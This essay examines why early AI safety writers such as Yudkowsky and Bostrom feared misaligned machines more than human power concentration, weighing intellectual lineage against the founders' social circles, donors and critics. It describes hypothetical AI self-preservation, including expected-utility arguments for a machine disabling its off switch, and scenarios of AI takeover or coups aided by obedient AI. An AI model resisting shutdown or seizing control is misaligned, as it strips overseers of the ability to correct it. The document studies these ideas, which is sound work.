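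In the last row of the table, the machine expects people to know when its work would be harmful. Disabling the switch would give it a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of doing harm, which would lower its expected utility from 0.72 to 0.54, so it would keep the switch. Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a machine safe. They imagined a machine instructed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which has to learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to carry out its instruction.

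The assumption that a machine's owner is harmless matters most for the choice between studying misalignment and studying power concentration. Soares and colleagues required a corrigible machine to let its programmers change it or turn it off, but they set no condition on what the programmers want, so a machine that met their definition perfectly would be as useful to a dictator as to anyone else.

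The calculation also applies to people. Suppose a president has a 0.9 chance of completing her programme if she stays in power, and a 0.2 chance of losing office first. Suppose also that she cares only about the programme. Her chance of completing it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 under the constitution, and would be 0.9 if she could abolish elections safely. But she would need soldiers and officials to help her, and they might refuse. If an attempt had a 30 per cent chance of failing and ending her career, her chance of completing the programme would fall to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so she would do better to obey the law. If machines that always obeyed her cut the risk of failure to 5 per cent, her chance would be 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86, so she would seize power.

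A president may value the constitution for its own sake, but this is no reason to apply the calculation only to the machine, because a machine could also have other values. The formal-lineage explanation therefore has to account for why the founders wrote about the machine that disables its off switch and so little about the president.

### Why machines and not rulers

How the theory reached the founders is part of the answer. The rational agent in economics is usually a person or a firm, but in Hutter's model it is the machine, and people are part of its environment. He expected humans to tell the machine what was good and bad by supplying its rewards. A reader who learns the theory this way will more easily ask what the machine might do to people than what some people might use it to do to others.

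But the founders' sources also included game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation between agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented it in the same book as expected utility. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists it among the fields on which Hutter's theory draws. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro discussed deterrence, crediting Carl Shulman with the point that an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and reveal it, to discourage others from attacking. So the founders had a theory of struggles for power, but in these works they mostly applied it to machines.

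The field's founders also had a reason to think that machines would fit the theory better than people. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Re: Collective Volition* that humans "aren't expected utility maximizers". Omohundro expected self-improving machines to rid themselves of the kinds of inconsistencies that evolution had left in humans. This would explain why someone who took the theory seriously worried more about machines than about people. But it is not a good reason to ignore human rulers, since a ruler can see the advantage of staying in power without being perfectly consistent. Bostrom himself discussed how instrumental convergence applied to humans.

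Omohundro suggested another difference. He compared his chess robot to a human sociopath and observed that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. On this view, society has a way to control dangerous people but not yet dangerous machines. This is a reasonable basis for choosing a problem, but it is a judgment about society, not part of the mathematics. The example of the president shows how obedient machines could make that judgment wrong.

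Bostrom came close to the question of power in his 2012 paper, when he considered several ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. If its designers could give it whatever goal they wanted, he wrote, we might predict its behaviour from "who will build it and what goals they will want it to have". Pursuing this idea would have led him to the builders' ambitions, but he spent the rest of the paper on instrumental convergence, which allows predictions even when nobody knows the machine's final goal.

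Bostrom's choice to study the AI rather than its builders is what we would expect if AI safety grew out of the theory of rational agents. A theorist can reason about agents with almost any goal at once, but needs facts about particular people to predict what they will want. A political scientist might have found the builders easier to study, so the choice seems to reflect Bostrom's training as well as the theory. MacKenzie similarly came to emphasise skills when explaining Pearson's quarrel with the Mendelians.

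The best internalist answer is that people can't seize power with a machine they can't control, so someone who doubts that advanced AI can be controlled has a good reason to study control before misuse. Burden et al. quote Yudkowsky's early "default scenario", in which the first self-improving AI could gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world". In that scenario, its builders' ambitions would make little difference unless they could choose its goals.

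If progress is gradual, however, people may have machines that obey well enough to help with a coup long before anyone builds one that could take over by itself. Burden et al. report that sudden leaps have been rare in the history of technology, though they think misaligned AI could be catastrophic even without one. So the argument for working on control first depends on a forecast about the speed of progress, which doesn't follow from expected utility theory.

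Yudkowsky did consider whose wishes a powerful machine should serve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. Builders who followed this proposal would not simply impose their own wishes. Yudkowsky thus turned a political question about who controls the machine into a technical one about what its goal should be. The theory of rational agents encourages this, because it represents everything that matters to an agent in its utility function.

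Yudkowsky had also heard a political objection by then. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003) quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who said that Yudkowsky's institute had failed to recognise the importance of politics in creating safe AI. Hibbard was writing about the political process and not specifically about coups, so the exchange does not show that Yudkowsky considered power concentration and rejected it. The theory of rational agents gives no reason to dismiss the suggestion that politics mattered, but Yudkowsky's expectation that a machine could quickly become all-powerful might have given him one, as might his social surroundings.

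### The Cold War origins of rational choice

The formal-lineage explanation treats the theory of rational agents as something the founders inherited. Historians have given largely externalist explanations of why there was so much of it to inherit. A working group at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, which included Paul Erickson and Lorraine Daston, studied "Cold War rationality", a loose combination of game theory, nuclear strategy, Bayesian decision theory and related subjects. The institute's account describes it as a product of the United States between 1945 and the early 1980s, and attributes its rise to lavish funding, to new institutions such as the RAND Corporation that linked universities with the military and industry, and to fear of a catastrophic war.

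Amadae quotes the group's book, *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, which says these researchers applied the term "rational actor" to business firms, chess players, the mafia, computers and nuclear superpowers. Omohundro's chess robot is both a chess player and a computer. Amadae argues that game theorists had reduced rational choice to following rules, which a machine could do as well as a person. If that is right, AI researchers could apply the theory to machines without changing it much.

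Amadae also argues that economists would probably not have accepted rational choice theory if the military had not paid for its early development. Economists were sceptical at first but had become some of its strongest supporters by the 1980s. The timing makes the influence indirect, since Amadae reports that RAND's staff had lost faith in game theory as a science of war by the 1960s. A comparison with countries where the military paid for less of this work would test the argument better.

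The main idea predates the Cold War, so the Cold War cannot explain where it came from. Russell notes that Antoine Arnauld recommended maximising expected value in 1662, and that Daniel Bernoulli introduced utility in 1738. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book before the Second World War had ended. But the Cold War can explain why so many economists, strategists and computer scientists were using these ideas a few decades later. Schiemann similarly traced German physicists' arguments against causality to physics, and the timing of those arguments to the physicists' culture.

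Military funding in the 1950s may help to explain why the theory was in the textbooks by 2000. But those textbooks were available to readers of every class, sex and race, so the funding does not show that the founders' social position, such as their wealth or friends, affected what they did with the theory.

The military history also makes the founders' neglect of power concentration harder to explain. Amadae describes strategists who used game theory to plan how one state could coerce another with nuclear weapons. Omohundro knew about the tradition's military side, since his 2011 slides list nuclear weapons and deterrence among von Neumann's subjects. If the founders had inherited the strategists' concerns along with their mathematics, they would have written more about people seeking power over other people.

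## The founding of AI safety explained by its founders' social position

The theory of rational agents gave AI safety's founders a reason to fear machines, but it applies to ambitious rulers too, and the founders wrote very little about those. Many critics think the founders' place in society explains this better than their mathematics does. The critics often run together four claims:

- Projection: people who run ruthless companies imagine that a powerful machine would behave as they do.
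- Experience: people whom existing abuses do not touch overlook them.
- Interest: founders and donors prefer a problem that leaves their own power unquestioned.
- Networks: a closed circle recruits and funds people who already agree with it.

These claims need different evidence. A programmer can overlook discrimination without benefiting from it, and a group of friends can keep repeating an idea that serves nobody's interests.

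### The founders and their donors

Yudkowsky was mostly self-educated, according to the encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had been involved with the Extropians, who wanted people to settle space and to create or become new kinds of minds. He founded his institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses, whom *Singularity Institute* (2011) describes as Internet entrepreneurs, provided the first money. By 2011 the institute's advisory board included Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

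Later donors also came largely from technology. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names Thiel's foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $5.4 million from Buterin and $1.6 million from Tallinn. But neither Open Philanthropy nor Ethereum existed in 2000, so the two largest of these donors may have helped the field grow later but cannot have influenced its founders' original choice of problem.

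A self-taught writer and an Oxford academic have little in common by schooling or occupation, but both are white men. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru describes effective altruism as "an overwhelmingly white male group". This movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, now funds much of AI safety, but it took shape about a decade after Yudkowsky founded his institute. White men also made up most of computer science and philosophy in 2000, and hardly any of them worried about misalignment, so race and sex alone can't explain why these two did.

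### Projection

In 2017 Elon Musk warned US state governors that AI threatened civilisation. He had earlier given the example of a strawberry-picking machine that covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that so many technologists took such stories seriously because the technology companies they already knew behaved like the machine. He wrote that a start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, and nobody in it asks whether this is a good idea. Billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing, he wrote, "because that's the attitude they adopted". Chiang was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

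If Chiang is right, people who built aggressive companies should fear such machines most, and people in gentler occupations should imagine gentler machines. Bostrom, an academic, does not fit this prediction, and neither does the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Ozy Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in human history.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), where he described Chiang's argument as one about projection. He said he was very reluctant to assume that a patient was projecting, because amateur therapists use the idea to dismiss real concerns. Some, he wrote, hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the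 children.

Alexander also argued that anyone can find resemblances of this kind. One could say that Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together and were thinking of themselves. Hollywood celebrities often talk about global warming, and some have behaved very badly, but nobody would conclude that global warming is a disguised image of Hollywood.

This objection weakens Chiang's argument because his main evidence is a resemblance that has another explanation. Economists commonly describe a firm as a rational agent that maximises profit, and AI safety's founders described a machine as a rational agent that maximises some other quantity. Two things described using the same theory will look alike, whatever the personality of the person describing them. Alexander makes a similar point when he calls corporations and superintelligent machines two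 kinds of non-human optimiser.

His argument that the fear did not come from Silicon Valley only partly succeeds. He points out that Bostrom worked at Oxford, that Yudkowsky was (he thinks) living in Chicago, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed the idea before the tycoons did. This is a good answer to anyone who says tycoons invented the idea, although two Internet entrepreneurs did help found Yudkowsky's institute. But Chiang was mainly asking why technologists accepted the idea. Projection could help explain why Musk found it convincing in 2017 even if it played no part in how Yudkowsky arrived at it.

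### Experience

The researcher Kate Crawford made the best-known argument from experience in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016). She called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into algorithms. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom perhaps the biggest threat was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". She argued that people who already faced bias had more immediate threats.

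If this argument is right, a field led by people whom discrimination does not harm will leave discrimination out of its research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tested a similar prediction and stated beforehand which results would contradict it. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research, 8 mentioned race (6 only incidentally), and none named Black communities.

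They acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions, since they assigned papers on social bias to "ethics" unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems. So they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever field they had assigned them to. Only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. Filters for toxic language are meant to make AI safer, but even papers showing that these filters harm speakers of African American English described this as an ethics problem.

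The study shows convincingly that safety research pays little attention to race, but it is much weaker evidence about why. Silva and Oduro classified papers but did not record their authors' backgrounds. They also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about the control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which are among the dangers people in the field discuss most. Nearly 94 per cent relied on automated measurements of models. Researchers who work this way will tend to leave out any harm they cannot measure by running a model, whether or not they have suffered it themselves.

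The argument from experience also explains the neglect of racial bias better than the neglect of power concentration, because a dictator with an obedient AI would threaten affluent white men too. Many of the founders may find a coup hard to imagine because they grew up in stable democracies, but Jaan Tallinn grew up in Estonia under Soviet rule and still became one of the main donors to research on misalignment.

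Crawford's remark about the apex predator suggests a more specific idea, that people at the top of society fear losing their place to something more intelligent. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses debates in which one speaker attributes talk of extinction to male status anxiety. This idea would explain why the founders feared a machine more than a politician. But it should apply equally to professors, surgeons and chess champions, very few of whom took up the subject in 2000.

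### Interest

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain how worrying about extinction could suit AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits. If it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. The worry costs them nothing in the near term, whereas taking responsibility for present harms would cost them something. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, call safety a "decoy" that draws critics' attention to technical details while a small group accumulates wealth and power. They acknowledge that this may not have been anyone's intention.

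Self-interest explains the neglect of power concentration more directly than projection or experience does. Researchers can treat misalignment as a fault in a machine, but to study power concentration they have to ask what the field's own donors might do with AI. If self-interest shaped the field, we should also find its researchers avoiding proposals that would cost those donors money.

Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, Brennan reports, which would cost investors far more than rules against biased algorithms. His early career is also hard to explain by self-interest. He and the Atkinses founded his institute to speed up the development of AI, and it turned to managing the risks only in 2005, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The conclusion that AI might kill everyone was an obstacle to their original project.

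A better version of the argument begins with that project. Someone who hopes to build an all-powerful machine has a motive to discuss how to design it safely rather than who should be allowed to own it. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that the machine should follow humanity's wishes fits this motive only partly, because it restrained the builders but still left them to build the machine. To avoid the circularity that Woolgar found in interest explanations, a historian would need separate evidence of the motive, such as letters in which the founders discussed the builders' power and decided not to write about it publicly.

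Vertesi and colleagues mostly describe how talk of safety benefits companies today. A company can benefit from an idea that somebody adopted twenty-five years ago for different reasons. Self-interest could still have affected the founding through selection, if donors funded people who worried about machines but not those who worried about tycoons. The evidence for that would be an early proposal to study AI and political power that the donors turned down.

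### Networks

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field maintains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. At each step she meets people who share the same concerns. Nobody in this example has to be selfish or prejudiced for the field to keep working on the same problem.

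Ahmed also thinks donors have helped the field's ideas spread beyond it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she points to philanthropic money that places journalists in major newsrooms.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area are often friends, housemates or couples. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, said it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the article is criticism from an insider.

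Researchers in a closed network should work mainly with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this on 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields had similar numbers of authors, so the figure would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

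However, specialists usually work with others in their own field, and the study does not compare the divide between AI safety and ethics with the divide between two other neighbouring fields. The headline figure also makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers as "mixed" because their work contained keywords from both fields.

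Not everyone inside the network agrees, either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts in the field, which found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. A commenter on the Transformer article objected that most researchers from MATS, a large training programme for the field, publish at mainstream conferences.

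All this evidence comes from a field with thousands of authors, and a network can preserve any idea. To explain why the idea was misalignment, we have to look at the circle around 2000. SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, existential risks and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), received its first message in February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its members regularly discussed machines more intelligent than people, a subject few political scientists had any reason to discuss. When one of them began to worry about AI, a superintelligent machine was the obvious thing to worry about.

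The study of men's universities that admitted women also found that the people around researchers affect their topics. For these reasons the network mechanism has the best support of the four. It is also closest to the formal-lineage explanation, because the members of the circle mainly shared a set of ideas.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism. They say the eugenicists' racism, classism and sexism remain widespread among people trying to build such AI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

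Critics often cite this work to support a social explanation, but its claim is partly about ideas. It traces present beliefs to earlier ones, as Stöltzner did for the Viennese physicists. If this is correct, people of any race or class who absorbed the same ideas should tend towards the same goals.

Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice, for example that human minds are not unique and that AI will be among the technologies that matter most for the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Brennan gives the example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Gebru and Torres place both men in this tradition, but Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, so their shared ancestry cannot explain why only Yudkowsky is afraid. Torres also once belonged to the tradition,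 as a philosopher of longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter most), and became one of its fiercest critics.

Müller and Spielkamp add another explanation based on ideas. They suspect that people who calculate expected values favour risks with short causal chains because these are easier to model. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might prevent countries from cooperating, which might leave them unable to deal with a catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but it has more steps and is hard to calculate. They say this suspicion needs empirical research. If they are right, the founders neglected politics because of their methods, an explanation very close to the formal-lineage one.

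### Predicting the choice in advance

A link between people's backgrounds and their opinions is easy to find once both are known. A harder test is whether an observer in the late 1990s who knew the founders' social position could have predicted what they would write. Programmers at that time had plenty of reasons to fear governments and monopolies. The US government had restricted the export of strong encryption for much of the decade, and in 1998 it sued Microsoft for abusing a monopoly. The observer might well have expected a group of programmers to worry about power concentration.

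| Mechanism | Why it fits a fear of misaligned machines | What it would fit as well |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | People from aggressive companies imagine an aggressive machine | Fear of an aggressive rival company |
| Experience | Existing abuses do not touch the founders | Fear of anything that threatens everybody, such as a pandemic or nuclear war |
| Interest | A faulty machine does not call the donors' wealth into question | Fear of governments, or no worry about AI at all |
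| Networks | The circle already talked about superintelligent machines | Enthusiasm for superintelligent machines |

The explanation from networks would have helped the observer most. Anyone who read the circle's mailing lists could have predicted that its members would write about superintelligent machines, but not that they would come to fear them. Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about such machines. The explanation from interest rules out some topics, but it doesn't favour misalignment over the many others that would have been equally harmless to donors. The explanations from projection and experience would have helped very little.

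The theory of rational agents explains the founders' fear of superintelligent machines better than their social circle does. An observer who knew that the founders would picture a machine as maximising expected utility could have worked out that it would resist being switched off. But this observer would not have predicted that the founders would neglect rulers, to whom the same calculation applies. The two explanations work better together than either does alone, because the founders' circle drew their attention to superintelligent machines and the theory gave them a reason to fear such machines.

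### Whether a belief's origin counts against it

Chiang accepted that the technologists' fears were probably genuine, but said they reflected an inability to see moderation as a virtue. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Even if Chiang is right about the source of the fears, they could still be well founded.

However, a belief's origin can affect how much weight other people should give to the fact that someone holds it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and then a group raises the alarm. If the group was 80 per cent likely to do so were the danger real and 10 per cent likely otherwise, the outsider's estimate should rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent. If the group's social position made it 80 per cent likely to raise the alarm in either case, the alarm carries no information,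 and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall to zero. Showing where the fear came from can remove a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal.

Anyone can check some of the group's arguments, such as the off-switch calculation, without knowing who made them. Estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction can't be checked in the same way because, as Müller and Spielkamp point out, they come from experts' personal judgments rather than from counting how often something has happened. When a conclusion depends on judgment, it is reasonable to ask what might have influenced the people judging.

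The critics' judgments need the same scrutiny. A University of Notre Dame page, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang as saying that most fears of technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it. Someone with that view would probably have seen capitalism in the strawberry-picking machine whether or not Silicon Valley was projecting.

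Ranking dangers depends even more on judgment than estimating a single danger does. Silva and Oduro report that when the physicist Max Tegmark was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone was extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it is a reason to put extinction first only if extinction is likely enough and work to prevent it would be effective enough. Brennan likewise thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, such as whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

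The founders' social position could have distorted their ranking of risks even if every argument they made was sound. Suppose misalignment and power concentration are equally dangerous, and a month's work on either produces one good argument for taking it seriously. A group that spends twenty months on misalignment and one on power concentration will have twenty good arguments for the first and one for the second, only because of how it spent its time.

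## People who shared the founders' circle or their theory, but not both

Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to a circle that talked about superintelligent machines, and they also reasoned about those machines as rational agents. From their careers alone, it is hard to tell which did more to make them worry about misalignment. Other people had only the circle or only the theory, so they can be compared. Outsiders who used the theory should also have come to worry if the theory mattered more, and members who used other theories should have if the circle did.

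| | Thought of AI mainly as a rational agent | Used mainly other ideas |
|---|---|---|
| In the founders' circle | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Andrew Critch | Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler |
| Outside the circle | Stuart Russell, several Chinese researchers | Norbert Wiener |

The "circle" means people who worked at the founders' institutes or wrote on the same forums. Everyone named in the table is a white man with technical training, so these cases, apart from the Chinese researchers, show nothing about the effects of race or sex. The cases mainly test the explanation from networks.

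### Robin Hanson's economics

Hanson is an economist who was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He has a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA (George Mason University, *Robin D. Hanson*). In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so fast that it went from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, while Hanson expected many competitors to advance together.

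Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that improves its tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

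Yudkowsky complained that the agents in Hanson's analysis were "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. He asked what would happen when someone redesigned the mind inside. Hanson replied in the post *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that every usable model leaves out almost everything. He added that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

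The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky supports the formal-lineage explanation. They belonged to the same circle and read each other's arguments closely, but they disagreed about the danger because Hanson reasoned from the history of competition and innovation, while Yudkowsky reasoned from the design of a single mind.

But Hanson's economics did not make power concentration his main concern either, although he came close. His UberTool story is about a company taking over the world. He also listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead, such as information leaks, shared standards and antitrust law. He wrote that anyone afraid of a single dominant competitor should promote the factors that narrow the gap.

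Yudkowsky's reply helps explain why he wrote so little about power. He objected that a mind more powerful than all others could still be "Friendly" if it had the right values. On this view, one agent's dominance is not dangerous in itself, because the danger depends on the agent's utility function. He also said that other people who thought about these topics often focused on "trust-busting", in which outsiders limit a competitor's power, while he gave most of his own attention to self-improvement. So by 2008 he knew of an approach based on limiting power and preferred a different one.

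Later in the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky nearly exchanged roles. Hanson imagined a legal system that gave almost all income to a few people, and dismissed it because nobody would enforce it. Yudkowsky asked exactly how a poor majority would replace such a system. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about the question.

Hanson is an imperfect example of someone with different tools. BenBella Books' *Robin Hanson* says he spent the nine years before he turned to economics working on artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics and hypertext. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that economics and AI share the theory of expected-utility maximisation. The disagreement was therefore less about the theory of rational agents than about whether one agent could outgrow all the others.

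Economists' record also gives reason to doubt that the theory is enough by itself. They had used it for decades, but Naudé still counted the existential risks of AI among the topics they neglected. When they do study AI agents, they tend to ask economic questions. For example, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) examines how such agents might shape markets and what institutions those markets would need. An economics professor commenting on the LessWrong post *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* said that colleagues typically assume AI will always be "a tool in people's hands". The professor is a self-described "doomer", however, so training in economics doesn't rule out fear of AI.

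### Eric Drexler's many services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, was working at Bostrom's institute when he published the report *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. In it he developed his idea of advanced AI as many limited services. As Burden et al. explain, people would combine these services to do things that no single one could. Drexler thought developers would build such services before general-purpose agents, and that they should, because services would be safer.

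A translation service that stops once it has translated a document gains little from staying on, so its owner has less reason to expect it to resist being switched off. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts, which would make a single general agent easier to train. If he is right, developers who start with services may still end up building agents.

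Like Hanson, Drexler belonged to the circle but doubted its usual picture of a single powerful agent. His case is weaker evidence than Hanson's because he was writing in 2019, when engineers had already built many successful AI systems that each did one job. He may have been responding to this new evidence more than to his training. Hanson was arguing in 2008, before the rapid progress of the 2010s.

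Drexler had also written about political power much earlier, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that states with self-replicating machines and advanced AI would no longer need their people's labour, and could therefore get rid of them. Many members of the founders' circle admired the book, so ignorance of this possibility cannot fully explain why the circle wrote so little about it.

### Stuart Russell and researchers in China

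Russell trained as a computer scientist and has spent his career in universities. He learned about rational agents independently of Yudkowsky and helped write the textbook that taught them to others. The first edition, from 1995, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" on what would follow from building intelligent machines, but it came to no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says he became convinced in 2013 that this question might be the most important one facing humanity.

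The question in the 1995 edition supports the formal-lineage explanation, because Russell was outside the circle and Yudkowsky's institute didn't exist yet. But Russell took another 18 years to make the danger a central concern. By then his own textbook cited Yudkowsky, so he did not reach his later view independently. His case is better evidence that the founders' arguments could persuade an expert who already knew the theory than that the theory alone leads people to recognise the danger.

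Most AI researchers who knew the theory didn't worry about human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), the mathematician Andrew Critch gave his rough impression of what researchers say when asked about it. He guessed that at least 30 per cent now accepted that it might happen, including those who thought it inevitable and saw nothing to be done. He thought the figure would have rounded to zero six years earlier. Those researchers had already learned about rational agents when almost none of them took the danger seriously. The change probably came from the publicity around Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, progress in AI, or both.

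Russell also gave more attention than the founders to what people might do with AI. He has campaigned against autonomous weapons, which could let a small group kill very large numbers of people, and helped make the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about them. This fits the idea that the founders paid less attention to human attackers because of their circle more than their theory. But by then Russell was no longer clearly outside the circle. He had written his 2015 research agenda with Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, and Dewey had worked at Bostrom's institute.

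Chinese researchers are further from the founders in nationality, language and politics. In May 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later Zhang and Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a *Science* article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

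These researchers show that people don't have to be white men or live near San Francisco to find the danger convincing. They aren't evidence that anyone in China discovered it independently, since a Chinese translation of *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2015 and Russell co-wrote the *Science* article. Their cases concern who accepts an existing idea, while the founders' case concerns who first took up the problem. Researchers in China may also have a political reason to write about disobedient machines, since writing about rulers who use obedient ones could get them into trouble.

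People's surroundings do seem to affect how soon they expect very capable AI to arrive, a judgment on which the fear of misalignment depends. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading AI conference. Asian respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task in about 30 years, while North Americans expected this to take 74 years. Both groups worked in the same field and had access to the same papers, so differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

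### Norbert Wiener's two worries

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He described something close to misalignment forty years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so he could not have gotten the idea from AI safety's founders.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with checkers programs that recorded past games and adjusted the weight they gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener inferred that a machine can find strategies its designers don't understand, and that it may act too quickly for anyone to work out what it is doing. He therefore wanted people to check, before starting such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine"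 was what they wanted.

Wiener gave two examples. A machine that learned from war games how to fight might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production might bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he could sell. The factory resembles Bostrom's later example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, except that Bostrom's machine has a reason to resist anyone who interferes. Wiener's factory owner can still switch the factory off, but he doesn't realize in time that he should.

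This difference shows what the theory of rational agents added. Without using that theory, Wiener saw that a machine could pursue the wrong goal. He said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games was not closely related to how the checkers programs worked, because it assumed perfect play. But he had no general argument that a machine would defend its goal. He came closest in a comparison with slavery, where he said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

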